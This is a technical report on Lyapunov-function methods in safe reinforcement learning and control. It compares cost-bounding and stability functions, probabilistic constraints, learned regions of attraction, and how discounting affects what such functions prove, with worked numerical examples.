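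By Ville's inequality, if L starts at 5, the robot has at most a 10% chance of ever entering a state where L is 50 or more. Mhamed and Gu derive a weaker statement, that the probability of being in a given state at a given time, multiplied by L in that state, is at most d₀. Ville's inequality covers all states where L is 50 or more, and all times, together.

The same argument works for the cost so far plus L(xₜ), which is also a nonnegative supermartingale. Since L is zero at the end, this sum ends up equal to the total cost, and Markov's bound follows as a special case. A monitor that tracks the sum can raise an alarm before the cost is incurred. If L(x₀) is 5, the chance that the sum ever reaches 100 is at most 5%.

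If single runs matter most, the designer can set a smaller budget or change the constraint. By Markov's inequality, a budget of 0.05 ensures that the total reaches 5 with probability at most 1%, but it also excludes many policies that would meet this 1% limit with a larger average cost. For changing the constraint, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes limits on an expected total, limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and limits that must hold with probability 1. It notes that the last kind usually gives more safety and less reward. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) treats an intermediate constraint, which requires the total cost of a run to stay within its budget with at least a given probability.

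Such constraints often require a policy with some memory. Mhamed and Gu give the example of a ten-step task with a cost limit of 5, in which the agent should stay in a costly state for five steps and then leave. It can't do this if its state doesn't include the cost so far.

### The probability of entering a forbidden region

Chow and colleagues add an extra bit to the state so that the first entry to a forbidden region incurs a cost of 1 and nothing afterwards incurs any. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of entering the region, and L(x₀) is an upper bound on that probability.

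The bit must change one step after the entry, once the cost has been counted. If it changes on entry, the cost is never counted. Chow and colleagues print one formula that changes the bit on entry, but the transition probabilities they then define have the correct delay.

With this constraint cost, L must be at least 1 in the forbidden region and must not rise on average before the system first enters it. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives the same bound, L(x₀), on the probability of ever entering the region. This is much closer to what a barrier function does than to a proof of stability. L separates the starting state from the forbidden region, but it does not restrict what the system does on the safe side, so the system may never settle down.

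Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) apply Ville's inequality to barrier functions in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. They use a function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and at most M everywhere. If the expected next value of h is always at least αh(x), for some α between 0 and 1, then the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most 1 − (h(x₀)/M)αᴷ. With α = 0.99 and the best possible start, h(x₀) = M, this bound weakens from 1% after one step to 63% after a hundred. Cosner and colleagues explain that a time limit is necessary because, if the noise has no maximum size, as with a normal distribution, the system is certain to leave any bounded set eventually. For such a system, an undiscounted L that starts below 1 can exist only if runs end, so termination must again be assumed.

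A designer can count every step in the forbidden region instead of adding the bit. The expected count is never smaller than the probability of entry, as both Chow and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues show, so limiting the expected count to 0.05 keeps the probability at or below 5%. But a low probability of entry doesn't guarantee a low expected count. If one run in twenty enters the region and stays for 100 steps, the probability of entry is 5%, but the expected count is 5. Mestres and colleagues therefore write that cumulative and probabilistic constraints are not equivalent. That is true when costs depend only on the original state and action, but adding the bit makes the constraints equivalent in the undiscounted case.

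### A hazard that is certain to be reached

Discounting breaks the link between the expected cost and the probability of entry. Take again the fixed route with a single obstacle at step 10 and γ = 0.9, but treat the obstacle as a hazard that the robot must not touch, and set a budget of 0.35. The table follows L, the policy's expected discounted cost, along the route:

| Step | L now | Constraint cost now | Cost now + 0.9 × next L |
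|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth columns agree, so the condition holds at every step. Because L also starts within the budget, the policy is feasible, even though it runs into the hazard every time.

The proof is correct. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to ending every run with probability 0.1 after each step, and 0.349 is the probability that such a run lasts long enough to reach step 10. This is the true probability of reaching the hazard if real runs end at random in this way, but not if γ is merely a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Without discounting, L would have to start at 1, and the policy would exceed the budget.

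Ville's inequality doesn't help here either. With discounting, the supermartingale is γᵗL(xₜ), so L itself can grow by a factor of 1/γ per step. In this example, γᵗL(xₜ) stays at 0.349 until the robot reaches the hazard.

A discounted bound still says something about the near future. A charge within the first N steps counts for at least γᴺ of its full value, so

P(entering the forbidden region by step N) ≤ L(x₀)/γᴺ.

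For the example and N = 10, this is 1, as it must be. For a more typical γ of 0.99 and a horizon of 100 steps, γᴺ is about 0.37, so a designer who wants at most a 5% probability of entry within that horizon needs a discounted budget of about 0.018.

The table also shows a weakness that does not depend on discounting, which is that the budget applies only to the starting state. From step 1 onwards, the expected remaining cost is above 0.35, so a robot that started there with the same budget would not be allowed to follow this policy. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this is too weak for a robot that has just reached a narrow passage near people, because a low average cost from the original start does not ensure a low expected cost from the passage. They require the expected remaining cost to stay within a limit, which may depend on the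 current state, after every possible sequence of events. If that limit is 0.35 everywhere, the policy in the table fails at step 1.

Their stronger constraint makes the problem harder. In one of their examples, a run is equally likely to start in either of two states, and both lead to a third state where the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A policy that depends only on the current state must always give up the reward, while one that also uses the starting state can collect it half the time. In an ordinary CMDP, some policy without memory is optimal. Gan and Mandal prove that under their constraint, finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal policies with memory.

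## What a stability Lyapunov function proves

A stability Lyapunov function V can prove that a system stays in a region, reaches a target, or converges to a target, depending on the exact condition V satisfies. Authors call the system "stable" in all three cases. Perkins and colleagues, for example, mostly call a system stable if it enters a target region at some finite time with probability 1. A control engineer would usually expect it to stay there as well.

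### Five claims about a target set

Perkins and Barto separate five properties that a controlled system can have in relation to a set T of states:

1. Remain: if the system starts in T, it never leaves.
2. Reach: the system enters T at some time.
3. Reach and remain: from some time on, the system is always in T.
4. Return: the system is in T at infinitely many steps, though it may leave in between.
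5. Converge: the distance between the system and T shrinks to zero.

Converging to a state is different from reaching it. For example, a number that starts at 2 and halves at every step converges to 0 but never reaches it. Each property can hold for certain or only with probability 1.

An agent can have the return property and still spend a long time outside the target region. Perkins and Barto add random disturbances to a pendulum's angle and ask an agent to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright. Because the disturbances have no maximum size, no controller can keep the pendulum there forever, but the pendulum also comes back with probability 1 under any controller. Every agent therefore has the return property. In tests of 999 seconds, an agent that chose among three constant torques sometimes spent the entire test outside the region. Another agent, which used controllers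 that steer towards the region, never spent more than 635 seconds outside.

### Reaching the target by a deadline

Perkins and Barto's first theorem proves the reach property and bounds the number of steps it takes. Suppose that V is positive in every state outside T, and that every allowed action from such a state either takes the system into T or lowers V by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0. Then the system enters T from x₀ within V(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up. (Perkins and Barto call this function L, but this report uses V for stability functions.)

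For example, if V starts at 7 and Δ is 0.5, the system reaches T within 14 steps. If it had not, each of those steps would have lowered V by at least 0.5, leaving V at most 7 − 14 × 0.5 = 0. But V is positive everywhere outside T, so this is impossible. The same argument works for any starting value and any Δ.

Until the system enters T, it also stays in the sublevel set where V ≤ V(x₀), with x₀ the starting state. The theorem doesn't cover what happens after that. To show that the system stays in T, the designer needs a further argument, usually about a controller that takes over when the system enters T.

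The condition covers every allowed action and every state that may follow, so the agent meets the deadline whichever allowed actions it takes. This is an advantage in reinforcement learning because, as Perkins and colleagues point out, some popular algorithms can diverge when they approximate values instead of storing one for each state.

### When only some steps go down

In a random system, the agent may not be able to lower V at every step. Perkins and Barto's second theorem requires only a chance of doing so. Suppose V is at most U everywhere outside T, and call an action suitable if it has a probability of at least p of entering T or lowering V by at least Δ. If the agent picks a suitable action with probability at least q at every step outside T, whatever happened before, then the system reaches T with probability 1.

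The proof looks for an unbroken run of successes. Let n be U/Δ, rounded up. By the first theorem, n successful steps in a row are enough to reach T from anywhere, and the probability of such a run is at least (pq)ⁿ. The probability that the system is still outside T after m blocks of n steps is therefore at most

(1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ,

which shrinks to zero as m grows.

It can shrink very slowly, though. With U = 7, Δ = 0.5 and pq = 0.5, a block of 14 steps has a guaranteed success probability of only 1 in 16,384. The theorem's upper bound on the average time to reach T is then about 229,000 steps, though the real time may be far shorter.

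The upper limit U is essential. If V had no upper limit, and rose by 1 with probability 0.9 and fell by 1 with probability 0.1 at each step, a system starting one unit above the target would have only a 1 in 9 chance of ever reaching it. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that such a limit is unusual in the literature on random systems, and suggest conditions on the average change of V as an alternative.

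The second theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system stays in a sublevel set, because V may rise whenever a step fails. In 2000, Perkins and colleagues compared two designs of this kind. In both, a fixed controller that lowers V takes over from the learning agent at random times. In one design, the agent may never raise V, so the system can't leave a sublevel set once it is inside. In the other, the agent may do anything between the controller's turns. The system still reaches the target with probability 1, but it can go anywhere on the way.

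### An experiment with and without the guarantee

Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiments directly test the difference between requiring descent and merely making it possible. The pendulum starts at rest, hanging down, with energy 0 in their units. Its energy is 2 when it is upright and at rest, and they set V to 2 minus the energy. Once the energy is exactly 2, the agent can switch the motor off, and the pendulum swings up and approaches the upright position by itself.

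One agent could choose only between two controllers that raise the energy by at least a fixed amount in each one-second action, so the first theorem applied. A second agent could also choose a constant torque in either direction. Perkins and Barto trained each agent in 25 runs of 20,000 trials each. After every learning trial they ran a test trial, in which the agent neither learned nor explored.

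| | Energy-raising controllers only | Constant torques as well |
|---|---|---|
| First ten learning trials that succeeded | 100% | 100% |
| First ten test trials that succeeded | 100% | 96% |
| Longest learning trial | 34.6 seconds | 80.9 seconds |
| Longest test trial | 35.2 seconds | Cut off after 900 steps |
| Average of the last 1,000 test trials | 21.0 seconds | 19.8 seconds |

The second agent did worse in tests than in learning because its guarantee depended on exploration. During learning, it picked a random action on one step in ten. Half of the available actions raise the energy, so the agent raised the energy with probability at least 0.05 on every step, and the second theorem applied. (Perkins and Barto put this probability at 0.1, which overlooks that half of the random actions don't raise the energy, but the theorem only requires a positive probability.) Without exploration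 in the tests, the agent could keep choosing the same constant torque, which makes the pendulum repeat one cycle forever.

After long training, however, the second agent was faster. Near the end of a swing the pendulum moves slowly, so pushing it in its direction of motion adds little energy. Pushing against the motion works better because it turns the pendulum round quickly, even though it briefly lowers the energy and raises V. The first agent couldn't do this. Perkins and Barto found a similar trade-off with a simulated three-joint robot arm. In the final tests without noise, the average cost was 320 with required descent and 284 without it, but the worst trial in any test had a cost of 2,412 with required descent and 244,510 without it.

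### Staying near, converging, and ending in a bounded region

Control engineers usually take a single equilibrium as the target and define stability in terms of distance from it. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines an equilibrium as stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a system that starts within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every system that starts close enough converges to it. A weaker claim, common when there are disturbances, is that the system eventually enters a bounded region around the target and stays there.

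The table shows a condition that is sufficient for each claim. In all three examples the target is 0 and V = x².

| Claim | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near | V never rises | x′ = −x |
| Stays near and converges | V falls in every state except the target; V and the dynamics are continuous | x′ = 0.5x |
| Ends in a bounded region | V falls by at least a fixed amount outside a set S around the target, and a step from inside S leads to a limited value of V | x′ = 0.5x + w, where the disturbance w is between −0.1 and 0.1 |

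In the first example, the state flips its sign at every step, so its distance from 0 never changes. The proof of the general claim uses the picture of V as a bowl. For any distance ε, some sublevel set lies within ε of the target, and a system that starts inside it can't climb out. With discrete steps, the proof must also rule out a jump over the rim of the bowl to another low place further away. Bof and colleagues leave this part out of their proof, but it follows from continuity, because a system close enough to an equilibrium can't move far in one step.

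Bof and colleagues use "Lyapunov function" for any V that meets the condition in the first row. Saying that a system "has a Lyapunov function" may therefore mean only that the system stays near its target.

Convergence to 0 requires V to fall, but V can fall at every step without the system converging to 0. Suppose a system's state x moves halfway towards 1 at each step when it is above 1, and halfway towards 0 otherwise. V = x² falls from every state except 0. But if x starts at 2, it moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, converging to 1. The drops in V shrink at each step, and x stays above 1.

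Continuity prevents V from levelling off above zero. Suppose it levelled off at some value c > 0. Around the states where V equals c, the drop in V is continuous and always positive, so on a closed and bounded set it has a smallest value, also positive. Once V is closer to c than this smallest drop, the next step takes it below c, which contradicts the assumption. The argument doesn't apply to the example because the example's dynamics jump at 1. A learned policy can cause such a jump by switching abruptly between actions. Perkins and Barto's agents do switch abruptly, but the fixed Δ in their theorem rules out drops that shrink toward zero.

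If V sometimes stays level, the system may still converge. Bof and colleagues state LaSalle's theorem for discrete time. If V never rises on a closed, bounded and forward invariant set, a system that starts in the set approaches the largest invariant set of states in which V stays level. This completes the proof for a hanging pendulum with friction, which can't stay at the top of a swing and so must approach an equilibrium. The upright position is also an equilibrium, but a pendulum that starts with less energy than it would have at rest upright can approach only the hanging one.

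A system can also converge to a point without staying near it. Take the pendulum from the experiment, with an energy of exactly 2 and the motor off. However close to upright it starts, if it is moving away, it falls, swings through the bottom and approaches upright from the other side. Perkins and Barto's trials begin with the pendulum hanging, so their claim of convergence holds, but the upright position isn't stable by Bof and colleagues' definition while the motor is off.

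The third example in the table can't converge, because the disturbance may push the state away from 0 at any time and raise V, for instance from 0 to 0.01. Let S be the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. Outside S, V falls by at least 0.0118 per step, so by Perkins and Barto's first theorem the system enters S. From inside S, the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.225 away from 0, so the system stays in S. If the system starts at 2, the theorem guarantees that it enters S within about 340 steps. A direct calculation shows that 6 steps are enough, because V falls much faster far from S.

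Engineers call this property uniform ultimate boundedness. *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2021), which studies how closely a learning controller makes a mechanical system follow a planned path, uses a standard definition. For a given bound b and any starting distance a, there must be a number of steps N after which the state always stays within b of the target. N may depend on a and b but not on when the system starts. Such a claim needs to state b, because a robot that ends up within a metre of its path and one that ends up within a millimetre are both ultimately bounded.

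Sometimes one can prove only that a system stays in a region, because the model is uncertain and the equilibrium's exact position is unknown. Tedrake adds an unknown constant between −1/4 and 1/4 to the system ẋ = −x + x³. The equilibrium near 0 moves with the constant, but the set where x²/2 ≤ 1/3 (|x| up to about 0.82) is forward invariant for every value of the constant. The smaller set where x²/2 ≤ 1/32 is not, because the constant can push the system out. A sublevel set inside an invariant one therefore needs its own check. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) assume that the target is an equilibrium of the real system as well as of the model. They write that without this assumption there is no hope of proving convergence to the target, although one could still show boundedness.

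### A region of attraction learned from data

Berkenkamp et al. (2017) prove convergence for a deterministic system whose dynamics are partly unknown. Their basic condition is the one in the table's second row, restricted to a sublevel set. If V falls in every state where V ≤ c, except at the target, then the set of these states is a region of attraction. This condition is hard to check because the agent doesn't know exactly where the system will go next and can't test infinitely many states.

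To deal with the first obstacle, the agent fits a statistical model to its measurements. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction for every state, action and round of learning at once. If this bound holds and V changes by at most K_V per unit of distance, V at the true next state is at most V at the predicted state plus K_V βσ.

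For the second obstacle, the agent checks the points of a grid and adds a safety margin for the states in between. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The condition at each grid point x in the sublevel set is

V(predicted next state) + K_V βσ < V(x) − Kτ,

where K = K_V K_f (K_π + 1) + K_V. Here K_f limits how fast the next state changes with the current state and action, and K_π limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state.

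The margin Kτ covers the effects of moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ. V at the current state changes by at most K_V τ. The action changes by at most K_π τ, so the state and action together change by at most (K_π + 1)τ. The next state therefore changes by at most K_f(K_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most K_V K_f(K_π + 1)τ. If every grid point passes with this margin, V also decreases at the states between them, and the whole sublevel set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

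For the halving system x′ = 0.5x with V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, K_π is 0 because there are no actions. K_V is 2 and K_f is 0.5, so K is 3. With τ = 0.01, the margin for the grid is 0.03. If βσ is 0.01 everywhere, the model's uncertainty adds 0.02, for a total of 0.05. If the predictions are exact, V falls by 0.75x² at each step. A grid point passes only if this fall is more than 0.05, so every grid point within about 0.26 of the target fails, although V does fall there.

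A finer grid and more data shrink this central area but can't remove it, because close enough to the target V is smaller than the margin, and V at the next state can't be negative. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this area by assuming that the initial policy already makes the system converge from a small set around the target. Their algorithm counts that policy's actions in this set as having passed the check. Without such an assumption, the check would show only that the system reaches the central area, and a designer could claim at most that it ends in a bounded region.

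The probability 1 − δ refers to whether the model is correct, not to the share of runs that converge. If δ is 0.05, then with probability at least 0.95 the model's intervals are correct everywhere, and every run that starts in the region converges. Otherwise, convergence isn't guaranteed, and many runs may fail for the same reason.

An exploratory action only has to lead to a state where V is still at most c, even if the model is as wrong as its intervals allow. It doesn't have to lower V, because the current policy can always bring the system back from such a state. Among these actions, the agent measures where its uncertainty is greatest, then updates the model and the policy and looks for the largest c that now passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that a finite number of measurements is enough to explore nearly everything the method could ever certify with the given V. This proof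 needs stronger assumptions about the smoothness of the unknown dynamics, and it assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region.

### The simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on a simulated pendulum. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and they used an estimate of its future cost as V. The agent's initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy used too little torque and had only a small region of attraction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum returned to upright with far better control than under the first policy.

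The experiment doesn't fully meet the theorem's premises. The theoretical values of β are cautious and would have slowed learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2. They note that the condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states jointly. The joint probability can be much lower. If each of 1,000 independent checks is right with probability 0.95, the chance that all are right is practically zero. Neighbouring states in a smooth model are far from independent, so the real probability is higher, but the experiment doesn't measure it. The experiment does show that the certified region was correct in this case, since the simulation allowed a comparison with the true region.

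The model's uncertainty is still worth including. In the 2016 paper, where the policy was fixed, Berkenkamp and colleagues also computed a region from the initial model alone, treating it as exact. The model's pendulum weighed 0.10 kg and had no friction, while the true one weighed 0.15 kg and had friction. The resulting region was too large and included states from which the real pendulum would fall. The region their algorithm certified after 100 measurements was smaller than the true region, partly because of the margin for the grid.

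The grid limits the method to small systems. A pendulum's state is two numbers, so a grid with 1,000 points per dimension has a million points. Perkins and Barto's robot arm has three angles and three velocities, so the same spacing would require 10¹⁸ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary. Later methods often replace the grid with samples or a neural network for V, which changes what the result proves.

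### A hazard on the way down

Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as staying in the region of attraction. This is enough for a pendulum that must not fall, but it doesn't prevent a system from hitting an object inside the region.

If the halving system runs on the entire number line, V = x² decreases from every state except 0, so every starting state belongs to the region of attraction. From x = 2, the states are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and V falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25. If there is a hazard between 0.9 and 1.1, where each step has a constraint cost of 1, the second state is inside it. The total constraint cost is then 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.5 even though V is a valid stability Lyapunov function.

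Whether the system hits the hazard depends on where it starts. From 3 it moves to 1.5 and then to 0.75, skipping over the hazard. From any state between 1.8 and 2.2, or between 3.6 and 4.4, it lands in the hazard. If the steps are snapshots of a continuous movement, the jump from 1.5 to 0.75 may also be unsafe, because the real system could pass through the hazard between snapshots.

The remedy is to use V's other guarantee, that the system never leaves a sublevel set it starts in. The lowest value of V in the hazard is 0.9² = 0.81. If the system starts where V is at most 0.8, within about 0.894 of the target, V never rises above 0.8 and the system can't enter the hazard. Its total constraint cost is then zero, which is within the budget. In general, the designer finds the lowest value of V among all hazardous states and allows only starting states where V is lower. The entire sublevel set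 has to be free of hazards, including any separate parts, because a system that moves in discrete steps can jump from one part to another.

This rule excludes many harmless starts. The system could start at 3 without landing in the hazard. It could also start at −8, because its state never changes sign and the hazard is on the positive side. A different V allows some of these starts. Let V be x² for positive x and x²/100 for negative x. This function is also zero only at the target and falls at every other state, but the set where it is at most 0.8 reaches from about −8.94 to 0.894. Both functions prove the same convergence, but the second is much better for avoiding the hazard because it allows more of the safe starts.

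The rule also applies to the learning algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues if the designer caps c. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a larger c, so without a cap the region may grow until it includes the hazard. With a cap, exploration also avoids the hazard, because exploratory actions must lead back into the same sublevel set.

A random system may leave a sublevel set of V, but if V never rises on average, Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever does. If V = x² and the system starts where V is 0.2, the probability of ever reaching a state where V is 0.81 or more is at most 0.2/0.81, or about 25%. Starting closer to the target lowers this bound, to about 1% at V = 0.008.

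## When one function can support both claims

A cost-bounding function L also proves convergence if costs are undiscounted and every step outside the target costs at least a fixed amount. A stability function V also bounds the total constraint cost if the cost of each step is never more than a fixed multiple of the fall in V on that step. Reinforcement learning usually discounts costs, in which case L can prove that a policy is within its budget even if the system diverges.

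### From a cost bound to convergence

Suppose that runs never end, that L satisfies d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) in every state, and that d is at least c > 0 in every state outside a set S. A run that spends N steps outside S has a total constraint cost of at least cN. The expected total is at most L(x₀), so

E[N] ≤ L(x₀)/c.

Because the expected number of steps outside S is finite, the actual number is finite with probability 1, so the system eventually stays in S. For example, suppose a robot drives forever with an undiscounted budget of 5, and each step on an obstacle has a cost of 1. It spends at most five steps on obstacles on average, and with probability 1 it eventually stops touching them. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it spends 50 or more steps on obstacles is at most 1/10.

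This conclusion is stronger than the recurrence in Foster's criterion. L cannot rise on average even inside S, so the average decrease from steps outside S is never made up, and the number of those steps is finite.

In the robot example, S is all the clear ground on the map, so the robot may still wander forever. A constraint cost that only marks hazards can't be used to prove convergence to a single state, because d would have to be positive everywhere else. If d = x², for instance, d is at least ε² at every step with |x| ≥ ε. The system then spends finitely many steps outside any interval around 0, however small, so it converges to 0.

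Even this kind of convergence may fail under a small disturbance. For example, a system might stay at 0 if it is exactly there, jump to 10 from any other state with |x| < 1, and return to 0 from any state with |x| ≥ 1. Let d be 1 where |x| ≥ 1 and 0 elsewhere. Setting L to 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else proves that the system spends at most one step outside the set where |x| < 1. If a disturbance adds 0.001 to every next state, the system moves from 0 to 0.001, then to 10.001, back to 0.001, and so on. It spends every other step outside the set, so its total constraint cost is infinite.

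L jumps from 0 to 1 right beside the target, so a tiny push can use up the whole reserve. One function most clearly supports both claims when there is no noise, d is positive everywhere except at the target, and L is continuous and zero at the target. L is then also a stability function. It is positive away from the target because it is at least d, and it falls by at least d at every step. If the dynamics are also continuous, a system that starts close enough to the target stays near it.

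### From convergence to a cost bound

Now suppose a designer has a stability function V and wants to know whether the system stays within a budget. If there is a number k such that

d(x) ≤ k × (V(x) − E[V(x′)])

in every state, then rearranging gives d(x) + E[kV(x′)] ≤ kV(x). So kV is a cost-bounding function, and the expected total constraint cost is at most kV(x₀).

The system x′ = 0.5x, with V = x², incurs a cost of 1 at each step where |x| is at least 1. V falls by 0.75x² per step, which is at least 0.75 wherever there is a cost, so k = 1/0.75 = 4/3 is large enough. From x = 2, the bound on total cost is 4/3 × 4 ≈ 5.33. The actual total is 2, because the system incurs a cost at x = 2 and x = 1 and then moves to 0.5, where the cost is zero.

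With a budget of 4.5, for example, the policy is feasible, but this V can't prove it. V = |x| can, because it falls by at least 0.5 wherever there is a charge, so k = 2 and the bound is 4. No other power of |x| gives a smaller bound. All of these functions prove the same convergence, so the designer's choice among them affects only the cost claim.

Sometimes no k exists. V doesn't fall at the target, so the constraint cost there must be zero. A motor that wears while it holds a pendulum upright violates this condition, and its total wear is infinite. Near the target, the cost must also shrink fast enough relative to the fall in V. With d = |x| and V = x², the ratio of the cost to the fall in V grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no k works, even though the halving system's total cost from 2 is only 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. V = |x| does work for this system and gives a bound of exactly 4.

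But changing V doesn't always help. Starting from 1, the system x′ = x/(1 + x) moves to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. V = x falls at every step, and the system converges to 0. But with d = x, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the total stays within any finite budget.

### What discounting breaks

Let L be a policy's expected discounted cost, so that L(x) = d(x) + γE[L(x′)]. Solving for the expected next value gives

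E[L(x′)] = (L(x) − d(x))/γ,

which is below L(x) exactly when

d(x) > (1 − γ)L(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present and future costs, because the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ², … add up to 1. So L falls on average only in states where the present cost is higher than this weighted average, and it rises if costs are going to rise.

A system that diverges slowly can therefore have a finite L. Let x′ = 1.02x, d = x² and γ = 0.9. Each discounted cost is 0.9 × 1.02² = 0.936 times the one before, so

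L = x²/(1 − 0.936) ≈ 15.7x².

Starting from x = 1, the policy stays within a discounted budget of 16, but the state grows by 2% per step and passes 50 within 200 steps. The condition for L to decrease fails everywhere because (1 − γ)L, about 1.57x², exceeds d, which is x². With γ = 0.97, the discounted total would be infinite and no L would exist.

Berkenkamp and colleagues write that value functions in reinforcement learning are Lyapunov functions if costs are strictly positive away from the target. (A value function gives a policy's expected future cost from each state.) They justify this with the equation for the undiscounted value, v(x) = r(x) + v(x′), where r is the cost. If undiscounted values are finite and the system has no noise, v does fall by r at every step. But the remark is false for discounted values, as the earlier example 15.7x² shows, and their pendulum experiment uses a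 discounted value. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem, because their algorithm uses the value function only as a candidate and checks separately that it falls.

### When the policy is optimal

The diverging example uses a fixed policy. A policy that minimises the discounted cost often avoids divergence, since costs grow when the state does, but whether it does so depends on γ.

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, give a sufficient condition for systems without noise. Suppose that the cost is positive away from the target and that the optimal value satisfies L(x) ≤ C × d(x) in every state for some C below 1/(1 − γ). Then, away from the target, d(x) ≥ L(x)/C > (1 − γ)L(x), so each step reduces L to at most (C − 1)/(Cγ) of its current value. Along with mild bounds on the cost near and far from the target, this proves asymptotic stability.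 In the diverging example, C is 15.7, above the limit of 10.

The condition is sufficient, but a system may converge without it. Gaitsgory and colleagues compute the optimal controller for a system that has two state variables and would diverge without control. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies another two-variable system, which converges slowly without control. In both examples the cost is quadratic in the state and the control action.

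| Example | L falls at every step | System converges |
|---|---|---|
| Gaitsgory and colleagues | γ of about 0.334 or more | γ of about 0.311 or more |
| De Brusse and colleagues | γ of 0.97 or more | γ below 0.02 or above 0.12 |

In the second row, increasing γ from 0.01 to 0.05 unexpectedly makes the system unstable. At γ = 0, the optimal controller does nothing because later states don't count towards its cost, and this system converges by itself. For γ between 0.02 and 0.12, the controller acts to reduce near-term costs and destabilises the system. Above 0.12, later costs carry enough weight for the controller to stabilise it again.

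For linear systems with quadratic costs, De Brusse and colleagues explain the mismatch by showing that the discounted value is a stability function for an imaginary system whose next state is √γ times the real one. This is because multiplying a quadratic cost by γ has the same effect as multiplying the state by √γ. In the diverging example, the imaginary state is multiplied by √0.9 × 1.02 ≈ 0.968 per step, so it converges while the real state diverges. They also prove that the real system is stable exactly when adding a suitable quadratic term can turn the discounted value into a stability function. That term can be negative in some states.

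For general nonlinear systems, *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves semiglobal practical stability. Roughly, for any bounded set of starting states and any small region around the target, some γ close enough to 1 ensures that the optimally controlled system ends up in that region. The proof assumes that the system can be steered to the target at limited cost and that a low cost indicates a state near the target. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. For systems with random noise, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) instead proves recurrence to a region around the target.

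A learned policy is rarely exactly optimal. Gaitsgory and colleagues show that the system still converges if the policy's error in each state is a small enough fraction of L. If the error doesn't vanish near the target, the system ends up in a region around the target, and this region grows with the error.

### Stability in mean cost

Some actor-critic methods require the value function to fall instead of relying on optimality. An actor-critic method trains one neural network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future costs. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) train the critic on a cost c that measures the distance from a target state or path, and use the critic as a Lyapunov function.

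They call a system stable in mean cost if the expected value of c shrinks to zero from every start where c is at most some number b. Their theorem requires a function L and positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that

α₁c(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ α₂c(x) in every state, and

E[L(x′) − L(x)] ≤ −α₃E[c(x)].

The second condition is a single inequality whose averages are taken over the states that the system visits in the long run, so L may rise in some states if it falls enough in others. Han and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a learner can't check infinitely many states but can estimate one average from data. They assume that the distribution of states converges to a unique long-run distribution, and that every starting state with c ≤ b has a chance of being sampled.

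The averaged condition is weaker evidence than it looks. By definition, one more step leaves the long-run distribution unchanged, so the average of L is the same before and after the step for any L with a finite average. The left side of the inequality is therefore zero, and the inequality holds only if the long-run average of c is already zero. With unlimited data, the condition restates the conclusion, and choosing L = c would work as well as choosing a value function. The proof also assumes that the probability density of the state is bounded. A continuous state that converges to a single point violates this assumption, because its density near that point grows without limit.

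During training, the algorithm estimates the inequality from stored steps, many from early in a run or from older policies. L can fall on average in such data, so the condition helps move the actor towards lower costs. The evidence that the resulting policies are stable comes mainly from tests. In one, the task was to keep a protein's concentration in a simulated gene network on a given oscillating curve. From 20 random starts, every run under the new method converged to the curve. Under soft actor-critic, a standard method without the stability condition, runs diverged in one network and kept oscillating around the curve in another.

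Han and colleagues also compared possible Lyapunov functions by training controllers to balance a pole on a cart. As the Lyapunov function, they used either the value function or the sum of costs over the next 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps. All the controllers reached similar costs, but those trained with longer horizons let the pole fall more often when a sudden force hit the system.

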